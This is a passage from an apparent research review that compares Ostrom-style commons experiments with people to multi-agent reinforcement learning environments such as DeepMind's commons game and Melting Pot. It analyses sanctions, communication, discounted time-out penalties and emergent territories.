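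The experiment had 33 groups and six periods. In three consecutive periods, the players could chat by text beforehand, punish one another during play, or do both. In the other three, they could do neither. Half of the designs began with the periods without chat or punishment, and half ended with them. Punishing cost one token and took two from the target.

Groups that began without being able to chat or punish emptied the grid in about 90 seconds, and did so even faster in the second and third periods. Groups that could chat typically agreed to wait for a set time before collecting, and also discussed where to harvest. In a regression over all the periods, being able to chat was associated with 92 more tokens for the group, on a base of roughly 300. Having been able to chat in the first half was associated with another 121. The effect of punishment on the total harvest was about 4 tokens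 and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Groups that hadn't talked punished about three times a period, which directly destroyed only about nine tokens, but the group gained nothing in return. Their punished players went on harvesting like everybody else, whereas players who had talked beforehand slowed down after a punishment. Janssen, Holahan and colleagues suggest that a silent penalty doesn't make clear what the target did wrong. The target may have taken too much, moved too fast or entered a place that someone else regarded as theirs, and has no way to find out which. A farmer in a Nepali village who gets a verbal warning about the irrigation rules can find out what they did wrong.

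Retaliation was another obstacle. Punished players retaliated 13% of the time when players could not communicate and 9% of the time when they could. In the games without communication, players named fear of revenge as an important reason for not punishing others.

The experimenters then withdrew these powers, with more puzzling results. Groups that had only talked in the first half kept up their harvests when they could no longer talk. Groups that had been able to talk and punish did significantly worse after losing both, but only if players had actually used punishment. Janssen, Holahan and colleagues conclude that punishment weakened the agreements. This is plausible, since people who keep a promise for fear of a fine have less reason to keep it once the fine is gone. But players chose whether to punish, so the groups that punished may have had more cheats to begin with.

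### Dividing up the screen

In an earlier experiment of this type, reported in *TURFS in the lab*, Janssen and Ostrom (2008) let people meet face to face between three rounds of play. (TURFs are territorial use rights in fisheries, areas of sea reserved for particular fishers.) The resource was open to everyone throughout. Groups that could not talk exhausted it quickly, while those that could talk divided up the space and found various ways to slow the harvest.

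The players used the meeting to make a rule about territories and then followed it in play. Nobody had supplied the territories, so they are emergent in the sense used for agents, at least within the experiment. The agreement covers two of Ostrom's principles, clear boundaries and a simple form of collective choice. Reinforcement learners can also end up in separate patches of a grid, but usually without a meeting to agree on the boundaries.

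The territories were not always original, because some participants had taken part in an earlier experiment that used private property to control harvesting. These participants were more effective at making rules, but their rules imitated the regime they already knew. Newcomers needed one more round to reach the same level of resource use, but came up with a much wider variety of arrangements.

In *Effect of rule choice in dynamic interactive spatial commons*, an experiment with the same type of resource, participants could pay to turn open access into private property, and half of them did. This is a more limited form of rule-making, because the experimenter designed the alternative and the players could only buy it or decline. Even so, groups that had private property in the second round behaved differently when open access returned in the third.

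### Do people need the sword at all?

In the 1992 experiments, fines without communication raised the surplus before costs were subtracted, but in the spatial game they did not. *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* reports that in another laboratory, peer punishment increased neither cooperation nor yield, whether or not players could make informal agreements. Communication was significantly more effective, and groups that could communicate did not need punishment.

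Much of peer punishment's good reputation comes from linear public-goods games, in which each player receives some money and may put any part of it into a common pot. Every unit in the pot is worth the same to the group. The group does best when everyone gives everything, so anyone who holds money back is plainly at fault. In a commons, however, some harvesting is right. Players have to calculate that 4 or 5 tokens is restraint and 8 is overuse, and two players who calculate differently will punish different people.

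This difference may explain part of the disagreement. *Promoting cooperation in nonlinear social dilemmas through peer punishment* directly compares a linear public-goods game with two nonlinear ones, including a common-pool resource. Punishment did improve cooperation in the commons, but the effect was weaker and took longer to appear, so a short experiment could easily miss it.

Even in public-goods games, punishment works less well when the people punished can strike back. Kamei and Tabero (2025), in *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games*, found only modest benefits from sanctions under this condition, both when individuals decided alone and when teams of three discussed the decision. In most villages, a fined farmer could also take revenge. The communities Ostrom studied dealt with this partly by having guards and officials act for the group, so that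 a fine was less likely to look like one neighbour's grudge.

Taken together, these experiments strongly support the value of communication, but give little support to the idea that a group needs only the power to punish. Ostrom's list has no separate principle for communication, presumably because villagers talk without any institution to provide for it. Communication can't be taken for granted among artificial agents, and a designer who gives them fines but no channel for messages recreates the conditions under which people do badly in the laboratory.

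Researchers disagree about how talk works. It may teach players how the resource behaves, help them coordinate, change what they expect of one another, or create a feeling of belonging and pressure to conform. The first two effects could in principle help any agent that can send and read messages, but the last requires agents that care what others think of them. In the spatial game, cooperation continued after the chat ended, which suggests that players kept either a plan or an attitude from it, but we can't tell which from this result.

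### What players can see

Players in the first experiments that allowed talking saw only the group's total, so they never learned who had broken an agreement. This is closer to monitoring the resource than to monitoring its users. It was enough when each player had 10 tokens, but with 25 tokens each, players left over a third of the surplus uncollected. Identifying who broke agreements might have helped, although the experiment did not test this separately.

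*The effect of constrained communication and limited information* (Janssen, Lee and Tyson) reports that people were less effective in Janssen's (2013) experiments, which gave them less information. One reason is that people with less information can police fewer kinds of rule. Rules about place or time can be checked without weighing a catch or counting trunks. Lobster fishers in Maine have permanent spots within a bay, and many irrigators take water at a fixed time. Some Alpine villages cut trees only on an agreed date, so anyone with an axe in the forest on another day is breaking the rule. Janssen argues that such rules also make people more confident that others will comply, and that quasi-voluntary compliance depends on this confidence. Players on a grid can use a rule about territory in the same way if they can see far enough to notice an intruder.

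*Advancing the understanding of behavior in social-ecological systems* (Janssen, Lindahl and Murphy, 2015) describes related experiments by others. Farmers in Pakistan who played an irrigation game cooperated more when everyone could see how much each person took. In a public-goods game, Ursula Kreitmair found more cooperation when players could choose whether to disclose their contributions than when disclosure was compulsory or impossible. So compulsory disclosure is not always the best form of monitoring. In another irrigation game in Pakistan, better information about water flows reduced social disapproval among the farmers but did not reduce inequality.

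### Small fines first

The field reviews disagree about how much graduated sanctions matter. The theorists Yoh Iwasa and Joung-Hun Lee argued in 2013 that starting with small penalties helps when people make mistakes or differ from one another. A small calculation shows how it can help when people make mistakes.

Suppose monitors sometimes report honest fishers by mistake. In each of ten seasons, an honest fisher has a 5% chance of being reported and a habitual cheat has a 50% chance, independently of the other seasons. Under a fixed fine of 22.5 per report, the cheat expects to pay 112.5 in total and the honest fisher 11.25. If the first report instead brings only a warning, the second a fine of 10, the third a fine of 20, and so on, the cheat still expects to pay 112.5, but the honest fisher expects to pay only about 1.1.

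If *a* is the honest fisher's chance of being reported and *b* is the cheat's, the honest fisher pays *a*/*b* of what the cheat pays under the fixed fine and (*a*/*b*)² under the rising one. The rising fine distinguishes cheats from honest fishers better because a run of reports is much stronger evidence of cheating than a single report.

Graduated penalties also make sense because some people stop after a warning and others only after a heavy fine. A fixed penalty high enough for the most stubborn is needlessly harsh on everyone else, and harsh penalties for small lapses reduce goodwill. But a graduated scheme hardly deters someone who plans to cheat once and leave. It also requires a record of past offenders, which is useless if offenders can change their names.

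Van Klingeren and Buskens (2024), in *Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources*, compared graduated and strict penalties among people playing a commons game, with schemes that were either imposed or chosen by the players. Graduated penalties were more effective in the long term, as one would expect if their advantage depends on accumulated offences. The results only partly supported an advantage for self-chosen schemes over imposed ones. "Long term" here means the later part of a laboratory game, so the result is encouraging for Ostrom's fifth principle but doesn't show how the principle works over generations.

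### Two hours, students and a menu of rules

The Indiana experiments lasted no more than two hours, and a period in the spatial game lasted four minutes. Members of laboratory groups have no children who will inherit the resource, and most can expect never to meet again. Vicken Hillis and Mark Lubell partly addressed this by letting groups in a public-goods game leave advice for later groups, though this is a much weaker connection than irrigators have with the next generation they raise. Groups that received advice and could also talk among themselves cooperated much more than groups with neither.

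The early games also left out how the resource itself changes, which affects the results. Janssen, Lindahl and Murphy note that people harvested more when experimenters made the resource change over time. In another experiment, groups that could talk became more cautious when overuse was more likely to push the resource into an unproductive state. An arrangement that works for one kind of resource may therefore fail for another, as Ostrom's second principle would predict.

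Most of the players in laboratory commons experiments were students, who may not play the way other people do. When Luis García-Barrios and colleagues ran a land-use game in Chiapas, Mexico, academics concentrated on forming coalitions, while farmers were more competitive. Researchers who tested only academics would have overestimated how cooperative local farmers would be.

The experimenter's control over the rules is a more serious limitation for comparing people with agents. Players in the 1992 series could choose the size of a fine, but the experimenter had already set how fining worked, what information it relied on and who could use it. Nobody could appoint a guard, expel a member or set up an appeal. Most of these experiments therefore test whether people use institutions they are given. The informal territories are an exception, but they depended on people being allowed to talk freely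 and on the resource having enough space to divide.

In a thesis, Smith (2023) turned all eight principles into rules for an adapted version of the board game Catan. In three groups, the shared resource almost always collapsed under the ordinary rules but did not collapse while the principles were in force. Smith tested only three groups and introduced all the rules together, so nobody can tell which rules prevented the collapse. The players also did not help devise any of the rules.

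Even when one of these games has no built-in institutions, the players arrive knowing what a promise is, what taking turns means and why people resent a cheat, and they use this knowledge as soon as they can communicate. A reinforcement learner starts without this knowledge. If it empties a grid in which it cannot communicate, it has done what people did in 90 seconds under the same conditions.

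## What a simulated commons allows agents to do

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), at the AI company DeepMind, turned the grid of tokens from the spatial laboratory experiments into a game for reinforcement learners. They called it the commons game in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, and DeepMind's later commons environments descend from it. The designers' decisions about what an agent can see, do and earn also determine which of Ostrom's principles the agents could display.

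### The commons game

Twelve agents walk around a grid and collect apples. An eaten apple can grow back in the same place. The chance at each step is 10% if more than four uneaten apples lie within two squares of it, 5% if three or four do, 1% if one or two do, and zero if none do. If the agents strip a patch bare, nothing grows back there until the episode ends after 1,000 steps and the game restarts with a full stock.

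At each step an agent chooses one of eight actions. It can move forward, backward, left or right, turn left or right, stand still, or fire a time-out beam. The beam is five squares wide and reaches up to 20 squares ahead, and any agent it hits leaves the game for 25 steps. Firing the beam doesn't directly change either agent's reward, but the target can't eat apples while it is out, and the shooter loses time aiming. Perolat and colleagues thought the beam was more realistic than the fines in the laboratory version because it affects what happens in the game and not just the scores.

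An agent sees 20 squares ahead and 10 to either side, with itself shown in blue and all other agents in red. Its policy comes from a neural network with two layers of 32 units, which takes in the current picture and estimates the long-run reward from each action. The network has no memory. A single picture shows where the others are but not what they have just done, so an agent may see a neighbour beside a bare patch without knowing whether that neighbour stripped it.

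Perolat and colleagues track the group with four measures: the total harvest, how equally the agents share it, how late in the episode they collect apples on average, and "peace", which falls as agents spend more time out of the game. These measure outcomes rather than institutions, so a hit on a poacher lowers the peace score by the same amount as a hit on a rival at a rich patch.

The researchers acknowledged that their agents cannot bargain, try to build consensus or appeal to local officials, as people who share a resource do. The game also covers only taking from the resource, not maintaining it, so the half of Ostrom's second principle about matching benefits to contributions does not apply.

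### What Melting Pot changed

Melting Pot is DeepMind's collection of multi-agent games for testing whether trained agents can cope with agents they didn't train with. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced it, and *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded it to more than 50 games. Three of them are versions of the commons game. In Commons Harvest: Open, any agent can reach any patch. In Closed, the apples grow in rooms that a single agent can defend. In Partnership, defending a room takes two agents, who must also trust each other not to overharvest.

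Apples return more slowly than in the 2017 game. An apple's chance of returning at each step is 2.5% with three or more neighbours, 0.5% with two and 0.1% with one. With one neighbour, an apple takes 1,000 steps to return on average, which is the length of an episode in the 2021 version. The agents also see less. Their window is 11 by 11 squares and extends nine squares ahead, one behind and five to either side.

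However, they can remember more. Their networks include an LSTM, a component that carries information from one step to the next, so an agent can in principle notice that an apple is gone and recall who was standing there.

Whether an agent can recognise a neighbour later depends on how the neighbour looks. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which tests a learning method on the open level, refers to two of the seven players as green and yellow, so the players apparently have individual colours. But Agapiou and colleagues moved each agent to a different player slot between training episodes. If the colours belong to the slots, the green player in one episode is probably a different agent in the next, and agents cannot carry a reputation from one episode to another.

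The agents still cannot talk. Leibo and colleagues named communication as the largest area of research they left out, and the laboratory experiments suggest that this omission matters a great deal. The agents also have to discover the rules of the game by exploring. An agent may learn that a beam removes whoever it hits, with no reason to believe that the others have learned it too.

### Seven kinds of rule

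In *Understanding Institutional Diversity*, Ostrom sorted rules into seven types by the part of a situation they govern. A Markov game can represent rules of every type.

| Type of rule | What it settles | Part of the Markov game | In the 2017 commons game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Which roles exist | The list of agents and their roles | One role, harvester |
| Boundary | Who enters or leaves a role, and how | The number of agents, the starting state, and the removal and return of agents in the transition rule | Twelve agents, no newcomers, 25 steps out after a hit |
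| Choice | What someone in a role may, must or must not do | Each agent's set of actions | Eight actions |
| Aggregation | How several people's choices combine into one result | The transition rule | Moves take effect together, with no votes |
| Information | Who can know what, and tell whom | The observation function | A limited view, all others in red, no messages |
| Payoff | The rewards and costs of actions and outcomes | The reward function | Reward for apples, none for hits |
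| Scope | Which outcomes people may bring about | The set of states and which of them the transition rule allows agents to reach | Agents can change who is where and which apples remain |

The parallel with position rules is especially close in Melting Pot 2.0, because a designer can give each role its own view and actions. But a fixed division of labour does badly in the tests, which draw each player independently from the trained population. Leibo and colleagues chose this method to favour agents that can take up whatever task is needed. Although a village can appoint one person as forest guard for the year, a population trained for Melting Pot does better if any member will guard when nobody else is.

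The table does not show which rules can be broken. A farmer can break a choice rule by opening a water gate out of turn, but an agent has only eight actions and cannot take a ninth. The transition rule sets both the 25-step time-out and the rate at which apples regrow. On a real pasture, people decide the fine for overgrazing but not how grass grows, whereas in the commons game both the penalty and the regrowth rate are fixed parts of the environment. Any rules that agents can break must therefore exist in their own conduct.

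Learning cannot alter the entries in the table. The transition rule, *T*, and the reward function depend only on the state and the agents' actions, and the observation function depends only on the state, so all three stay the same when training replaces one policy with another. The agents then visit different states and earn different amounts under the same rules. Even if all twelve agents would do better with a time-out of 10 steps, they have no way to set it.

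This limitation comes from the design of the game, not from Markov games in general. A designer could add a number *r* to the state for the current catch limit, give the agents an action for voting on it, and write a transition rule that changes *r* when a majority agrees. The agents would then have a collective-choice rule, as they do in some later environments for language-model agents. How a vote changes *r* would be part of *T*, so the agents could not change it unless the designer also put the voting rule in the state. These levels of rules correspond to Ostrom's, except that the designer decides how many there are.

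The commons game has no such number and no vote, so the third principle cannot apply in its ordinary form. The seventh depends on the third, because a right to make rules means little to agents that have no way to make them. The game also has no official inside it to recognise or deny that right. The outside authority is the designer, who sets the terms and restores the apples after every episode.

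Nested enterprises need several organised groups, but the game has only one group, and it is unorganised. The game therefore leaves out coordination between groups, such as that found in the rice terraces of Bali, which Lansing and Kremer modelled in 1993. *Self-Governing Multi-Agent Systems*, a set of lecture slides by Pitt and Mertzani (2024), uses the terraces as an example. Water is scarce, so neighbouring farmers' associations do better if they plant at different times. But pests die out when all the fields in an area lie fallow together, which favours planting at the same time. Harvests were highest when water temples coordinated planting among groups of associations, at a scale between the single association and the whole catchment. Agents can discover this kind of solution only in an environment with more than one scale of organisation.

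Ostrom (2011) warned in *Background on the Institutional Analysis and Development Framework* against applying models to situations that do not closely fit their assumptions. The commons game is much closer to what she called a single-tier world than to a community that governs itself.

### Can a shared habit be a rule?

Agapiou and colleagues are more hopeful. They describe training in Melting Pot as a chance for agents to form "their own artificial civil society", with its own conventions, norms and institutions. Hertz and colleagues likewise suggest, drawing on Ostrom, that norms and institutions may evolve through a kind of group-level trial and error. On this view, agents have a rule if they settle into a stable pattern of conduct and punish departures from it, even if they never voted on it.

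The mathematics gives this view some support. To a single agent, the other agents are part of the environment. Let *a* be its own action and *b* the combined actions of the others, who choose *b* in state *s* with probability *π*(*b* | *s*). The probability that the agent's action leads to state *s*′ is then

*P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) = Σ *π*(*b* | *s*) *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*, *b*),

where the sum runs over everything the others might do. Although *T* is fixed, *P* changes whenever the others change their conduct. Suppose they all learn to fire at anyone who enters the northern room and hit 80% of the time. For this agent, entering the room used to lead to apples and now usually leads to 25 steps of absence. The others have changed its boundary rule and its payoffs without touching the designer's code.

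Agents in a fixed Markov game can have institutions even though they cannot change the rules of the game. Villagers cannot change the laws of nature either, and a rule about water exists only because people act on it. Agents can have boundaries that others enforce in much the same way, and some learn to hold territories when they have a beam and the map has a few doorways. Melting Pot can help to check whether such a boundary has become a norm, because some of its tests place a newcomer that can no longer learn among established residents.

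The argument is weaker for rules in Crawford and Ostrom's sense, which require the group to have chosen the penalty collectively. Independent learners reach a stable pattern through many small adjustments, each raising one agent's expected reward. They never compare two possible limits and choose one, and no agent that preferred the other limit has to accept the result. Fishers can change their catch limit in a single meeting, but a trained population tested without further learning keeps the same policies and can change its behavior only in ways those policies already contain.

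Agents' policies could, in principle, include a procedure for making collective decisions. Suppose that at the start of each episode the agents turned left to vote for leaving two apples in every patch and right to vote for leaving three. If they all counted the votes, remembered and followed the result, and fired at anyone who didn't follow it, they would have collective choice in a game with no built-in voting. The agents of 2017 cannot do this by themselves, because they forget the count as soon as it is over. Agents with memory might, if they could see enough of the voters. But turning earns no reward, and an agent has no reason to count turns until the others already act on the count. People could agree on such a scheme in one sentence, while independent learners would have to discover all its parts by chance at about the same time.

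Even then, the vote could only affect how the agents use the actions they have. It could not shorten the time-out or widen any agent's view. The designer sets the size of the penalty, which makes the fifth principle, graduated sanctions, harder to express than it first appears.

### What a time-out costs

A time-out of 25 steps out of 1,000 looks like a light penalty, but a learner that discounts the future does not treat it as one. Perolat and colleagues used a default discount factor of 0.99, and Agapiou and colleagues used the same value. Suppose an agent harvests *h* apples at every step. Its discounted future is then worth

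*h*(1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = *h*/(1 − 0.99) = 100*h*.

(Stopping the sum after 1,000 steps makes almost no difference.) If the agent is out of the game for the first 25 steps, it loses

*h*(1 − 0.99²⁵)/(1 − 0.99) ≈ 22*h*,

or about 22% of the total. Measured against the whole episode without discounting, the loss is 2.5%. An experimenter who counts apples and an agent that maximises discounted reward therefore differ by a factor of nine about how harsh the penalty is.

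| Length of time-out | Share of a 1,000-step episode | Share of the agent's discounted future |
|---|---|---|
| 4 steps | 0.4% | 4% |
| 25 steps | 2.5% | 22% |
| 50 steps | 5% | 39% |
| 100 steps | 10% | 63% |
| 400 steps | 40% | 98% |

The penalty is also large compared with what an offender gains. An agent that harvests one apple every five steps loses the equivalent of 4.4 apples, after discounting, when a beam removes it for 25 steps. If a hit were certain, it would cancel the gain from taking four extra apples. The penalty is therefore much harsher than the small first fines in Ostrom's long-lived communities, and it leaves little room for escalation. Going from 25 steps to 400 multiplies the time lost by 16 but the discounted loss by less than five, because the agent discounts the later steps heavily.

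A shorter time-out would make a better first warning. meltingpot-pz's *Commons Harvest*, the documentation of an independent port of the Melting Pot levels, lists a time-out of only 4 steps, which removes about 4% of an agent's discounted future reward. That is closer to a small fine, but it also does less to keep an intruder out of a patch.

Delay has an even stronger effect. The weight on a reward halves about every 69 steps, and 500 steps ahead it is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.66%. A 25-step time-out due in 500 steps matters to the agent today about as much as missing 0.15 steps of harvesting. So the prospect of a heavier penalty for the next offence deters an agent only if that offence would follow soon. In the villages, a farmer who steals water this summer can expect the neighbours to still remember and care about it next summer.

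The discount also gives agents less reason to conserve apples. In Melting Pot, an eaten apple with one other apple nearby has a 0.1% chance of regrowing at each step. Even if an agent were certain to eat the apple when it first regrew, that would be worth only about 0.09 of an apple now.

These figures assume a steady harvest. An agent loses more from a time-out if the others strip its patch while it is away, and less if the patch was about to run out anyway. Nobody tells the agent about this loss in advance, so it has to learn about it by being hit.

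### Recognising a repeat offender

A beam alone is not enough for penalties that rise with each offence, because somebody must also recognise the offender, remember the earlier offence, and have a heavier penalty available than the last one.

The 2017 game provides none of these directly. Each agent sees all the others as red, the network keeps no memory of earlier frames, and every hit removes its target for 25 steps. An agent could make the penalty heavier by hitting the same target again when it returns, but without memory or distinguishing colours, it cannot reserve this for repeat offenders. Agents can fire more often in one place than in another because of what is in front of them at the time, such as how many apples are left, but not because of any agent's past behaviour.

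In Melting Pot's commons levels, agents have memory and apparently also individual colours within an episode. But each hit carries a fixed penalty, so an agent can punish a second-time offender more only by continuing to attack, which takes time away from harvesting. Each agent's memory is private. If one agent sees the green player strip a patch, it cannot tell the others, and they will treat green's next offence as the first unless they also saw the earlier one. A village with graduated sanctions needs some shared record of offences, even if only gossip or a cow standing where everyone can see it.

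Another Melting Pot game, Allelopathic Harvest, has a visible record of who has recently been hit. Its 16 players plant and eat berries of three colours. A player that is hit once freezes for 25 steps and carries a mark that everyone can see. A second hit within 50 steps of the first removes the player for 25 steps and takes away 10 points of reward. If no second hit comes, the mark fades. Players change colour according to what they plant, so colour is an unreliable guide to identity, but the mark still shows which players were recently hit. For a player that earns 0.2 points per step, the lost reward alone equals 50 steps of harvesting.

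The designers built this escalation into the environment. The mark also shows only that a player was hit, not whether the player had done anything wrong. A player attacked by a rival for its berries carries the same mark as one punished for refusing to plant, and the next attacker can inflict the heavier penalty on either. The environment therefore records the earlier hit and raises the penalty, but the agents would still have to tie that penalty to an offence.

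Agapiou and colleagues gave every player a unique colour in Territory, a game about claiming walls by painting them. A player who is hit twice is out for the rest of the episode. This is a faster escalation than in Ostrom's communities, which excluded people, if at all, only after a series of smaller penalties.

### Rules that a program can rewrite

Two groups of computer scientists instead wrote the rules separately from the world in which the agents act. Their programs can therefore represent an agent breaking a rule, and can replace one rule with another without changing anything else.

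*A Computational Model of the Institutional Analysis and Development Framework* (Montes, 2021) was the first attempt to turn Ostrom's framework for analysing institutions into a computational model. Nieves Montes later developed the model with Nardine Osman and Carles Sierra, and it also appears in their *A Computational Model of Ostrom's Institutional Analysis and Development Framework (Extended Abstract)*. Ostrom's framework describes a situation by its participants, their positions, the actions open to them, what they know and what they stand to gain, and treats the rules as one of the influences on all of these. Montes wrote a formal language for such descriptions, the Action Situation Language. A program turns a description in this language into a game tree, and standard methods from game theory then predict what self-interested players would do. The analyst can change a rule and run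 the program again.

One of the test cases is Ostrom's game about fishers competing for fishing spots. A simple version with invented numbers shows what this kind of what-if analysis can find. Two fishers choose between a spot worth 10 and a spot worth 6. If they pick the same one, they fight, each has an even chance of getting the catch, and each suffers damage worth 2. Each therefore expects 3 if they meet at the better spot and 1 if they meet at the worse one. If they can't settle who goes where, the symmetrical equilibrium is for each to choose the better spot three times out of four, and each expects 4.75. If a rule has them take turns at the better spot, each averages 8, and neither gains by cheating, because going there out of turn brings 3 instead of 6. This rule is close to what the fishers at Alanya worked out over ten years of experiments.

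Agents could use such a tool to compare rules before adopting one, which is part of what a village meeting does, but they would still need a way to choose. The predictions also assume that players know the rules and can work out the consequences, while Melting Pot's agents have to learn both the rules and what the others will do through play.

Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis (2012), in *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions*, started from Ostrom's design principles. They considered computer networks that have to share something scarce, such as battery power or bandwidth, with no central control and with members that make mistakes or cheat. They argued that in such systems it matters more that the mechanism for distributing resources endures than that the distribution is optimal. Endurance was also Ostrom's standard, whereas Melting Pot scores a population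 on the average reward of its members.

They wrote the first six principles as logical axioms in the Event Calculus, a notation for stating which events make a fact true or false and what holds in between. On the lake, for example, an axiom might state that when a speaker declares that a vote for 8 tons has carried, the limit changes from 10 to 8, provided that the speaker is the chair and a majority did vote for 8. The same announcement from anyone else changes nothing. Philosophers and computer scientists call the chair's ability to change the limit this way institutional power. It has no counterpart in the commons game, where every agent's actions have the same purely physical effects.

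Pitt and Mertzani explain how each principle becomes a procedure. Boundaries become procedures for assigning roles and controlling access. To fit rules to local conditions, the program lists the components that members may change and includes a procedure for changing them. Collective choice becomes voting, monitoring becomes event recognition, and conflict resolution becomes structured argument and appeal. Graduated sanctions become obligations with penalties. The procedures have levels that match Ostrom's operational, collective-choice and constitutional rules.

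The test was a repeated game in which every agent needs more than it has. In each round an agent finds out what it has (*g*) and what it needs (*q*), asks for an amount, puts some of what it has (*p*) into a common pool, receives an allocation, and takes an amount *r*′ from the pool. It ends the round with *R* = *r*′ + *g* − *p*. Its payoff is

*aq* + *b*(*R* − *q*) if it has enough, and *aR* − *c*(*q* − *R*) if it falls short,

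with *a* > *c* > *b*, so meeting a need matters more than having a surplus. Let *a*, *c* and *b* be 4, 2 and 1, and consider an agent that has 0.4 and needs 0.6. If it puts in everything and receives 0.4, its payoff is 1.2. If it puts in nothing and still receives 0.4, its payoff is 2.6. It can also cheat by exaggerating its need or by taking more than its allocation. The last kind of cheating is possible because the program separates the allocation, which is an institutional fact, from what is physically in the pool. There is a rule here that an agent can break, and so something for monitors and sanctions to respond to.

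In the simulations, the more principles an institution had in force, the more likely it was to keep a high membership and sustain the resource. This matches the pattern that Baggio, Barnett and colleagues found in field cases. The simulations also show that six of the principles are precise enough to run as a program, but not that agents would come up with them. Pitt and Mertzani explicitly advise designers to supply the principles rather than wait for them to evolve.

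Ostrom's last two principles are treated differently because they concern relations between institutions. Nested enterprises describe a structure of several institutions, and the right to organise limits what one institution may impose on another. A program for a single institution can run without either principle.

Letting members rewrite the rules also creates a logical difficulty. Suppose a group has a rule that a majority may change any rule, including this one, and a majority adopts a new rule that no rule may ever be changed. The new rule is valid only because of the old one, which it contradicts. The philosopher Peter Suber argued that any system of rules that allows unrestricted changes to itself will end in paradox, and Pitt and Mertzani ask whether the same is true of self-organising software. A designer can avoid the problem by keeping control of the highest level of rules, but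 the agents then cannot amend their own constitution.

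## What reinforcement learners discover on their own

In a 2017 experiment by Perolat and colleagues, agents could collect apples and use a beam over thousands of attempts, but they had no record of past harvests and no way to vote or talk. Any order they reached came from trial and error. The experiment's neural networks are tiny by current standards, but researchers were still reproducing it in 2026.

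The first experiment put one agent alone on a small map, where a player moving at random will sometimes eat every apple, which ends the supply. The agent learned to harvest almost as well as possible, leaving enough apples for regrowth. This kind of learner can learn restraint when all the losses from overharvesting fall on it, as they would on the sole owner of a lake.

### Plenty, collapse and recovery

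Twelve agents then learned at the same time on a large open map, each from only its own reward. For about 900 episodes the apples stayed plentiful, mostly because the agents were bad at collecting them. They wandered, ate what they came across, and left the rest to regrow. The total harvest in this period was close to its peak. The agents also tried the beam, got nothing from it, and soon stopped using it.

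Next, each agent became better at harvesting, which left all of them worse off. From about episode 900 they headed for the densest patches and stripped them as fast as they could. At the low point, the apples ran out about 500 steps into the episode, and the group collected less than half as much as it had when moving at random.

The recovery began with fighting at about episode 1,500. When very few apples remained, an agent that removed a rival could eat the apples the rival would have taken. The agents first learned to fire at rivals when apples were extremely scarce, then began to do so when apples were more and more plentiful. As peace declined, the total harvest and its sustainability rose. After thousands of episodes, both were slightly higher than when the agents were untrained.

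Perolat and colleagues attribute the recovery to having fewer agents on the map. If the beam hits every agent ten times in an episode, each is away for 250 of the 1,000 steps, and on average only nine of the twelve are harvesting. The apples can support nine harvesters more easily than twelve. In a second run without the beam, sustainability ended considerably lower, and the agents often ran out of apples before the episode ended.

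That comparison shows that the beam protects the apples, but not how. It could work by removing agents, which cannot eat while they are out of the game, or by deterring them, if they learn to avoid behavior that draws fire. Only deterrence resembles a village fine. An experimenter could distinguish the two by switching off both the beam and learning for a few episodes after training. Agents that had learned restraint would go on leaving apples for a while, but if the beam had worked only by removing agents, the twelve skilled harvesters would strip the map immediately.

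### A territory with one armed owner

Perolat and colleagues also tested whether an agent would learn to keep others out of part of the map. This required giving one agent an advantage, so they let only one of the twelve use the beam. That agent learned to hold a particular area, drive the others out and harvest sustainably inside it. It moved over a smaller range than the other eleven and collected more apples. The others generally exhausted the rest of the map.

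In another set of runs, all twelve agents had the beam, but the researchers changed the walls. When each region had a single entrance, agents could defend it, and harvests became unequal. The first agent to learn to keep others out could take most of the apples for a long time. The others eventually caught up if the regions were equally rich, but never did if one region was richer. With three entrances to each region, or no interior walls, the early leader had no lasting advantage.

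Ostrom's first principle, clear boundaries, separates those who have a right to use the resource from those who do not, as the list of licensed fishers did at Alanya. The areas defended by the armed agent don't meet this principle, because its boundary divides the group and keeps eleven members away from apples they could previously reach. The agents did learn to defend areas without being directly rewarded for it. Territories also exist in real fisheries, as Perolat and colleagues point out, and people in laboratory games have agreed on them.

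That is closer to enclosure, the conversion of shared land into private land. *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (2026) distinguishes enclosure from collapse, arguing that the commons of preindustrial England were stolen and did not fail. It summarises Ostrom's conditions as internal governance and some policing of the boundary. The armed agent polices the boundary, but there is no group inside it to govern. Its apples survive because, as with the single agent on the small map, one agent bears the whole loss from overharvesting.

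A division into private areas could still be an institution if the whole group upheld it. People in the laboratory came closer to this. Hertz and colleagues note that when participants could talk but not punish, they divided the space into regions of equal size. Among the agents, the division depended on who had the weapon or who first learned to use a doorway. The experimenters had also created much of what made exclusion possible, by disarming eleven agents in one case and building walls in the other. On the open map, where all twelve agents had the weapon, Perolat and colleagues report that conflict spread and no settled territories formed.

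A territory would be more than one agent's strategy if the other agents stayed out even when the owner was away, or if they fired at intruders themselves. In the run with only one armed agent, the others could not have fired at intruders.

Independent learners have come closer to a shared order in other games. Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that agents with no built-in social motive could invent a dominance hierarchy, enforce it and pass it on to new populations. Its structure resembled those of chickens, mice and fish. Ostrom's long-lived communities also passed their order on to newcomers. But a hierarchy that settles who gives way to whom need not limit how much anyone takes, and the agents at the top may take too much.

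### Is a time-out a sanction?

A sanction responds to an offence. The 2017 agents had no agreed limit on harvesting, so the most generous test for sanctioning is whether they fired more at agents that took too much, as if a limit existed. According to Perolat and colleagues, they fired to get apples for themselves. This would lead an agent to hit any agent between it and the food, even one that had eaten nothing all episode.

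Recordings of play could settle the matter. For every moment when one agent has another within range, let *h* be the number of apples the second agent has taken in the last 50 steps, *a* the number of apples near it, and *d* its distance. An analyst would then estimate

log-odds of firing = *b*₀ + *b*₁*h* + *b*₂*a* + *b*₃*d*.

If time-outs work as sanctions, *b*₁ should be positive: agents should fire more at heavy harvesters even when the distance and the nearby food are the same. If agents are simply competing for apples, *b*₁ should be near zero. The other two terms are essential because heavy harvesters tend to stand in rich patches, where a rival has most to gain from removing them. The analyst must also count only apples taken before the shot, because a hit stops its target from eating, and comparing whole-episode totals could make the agents hit most often look the most restrained.

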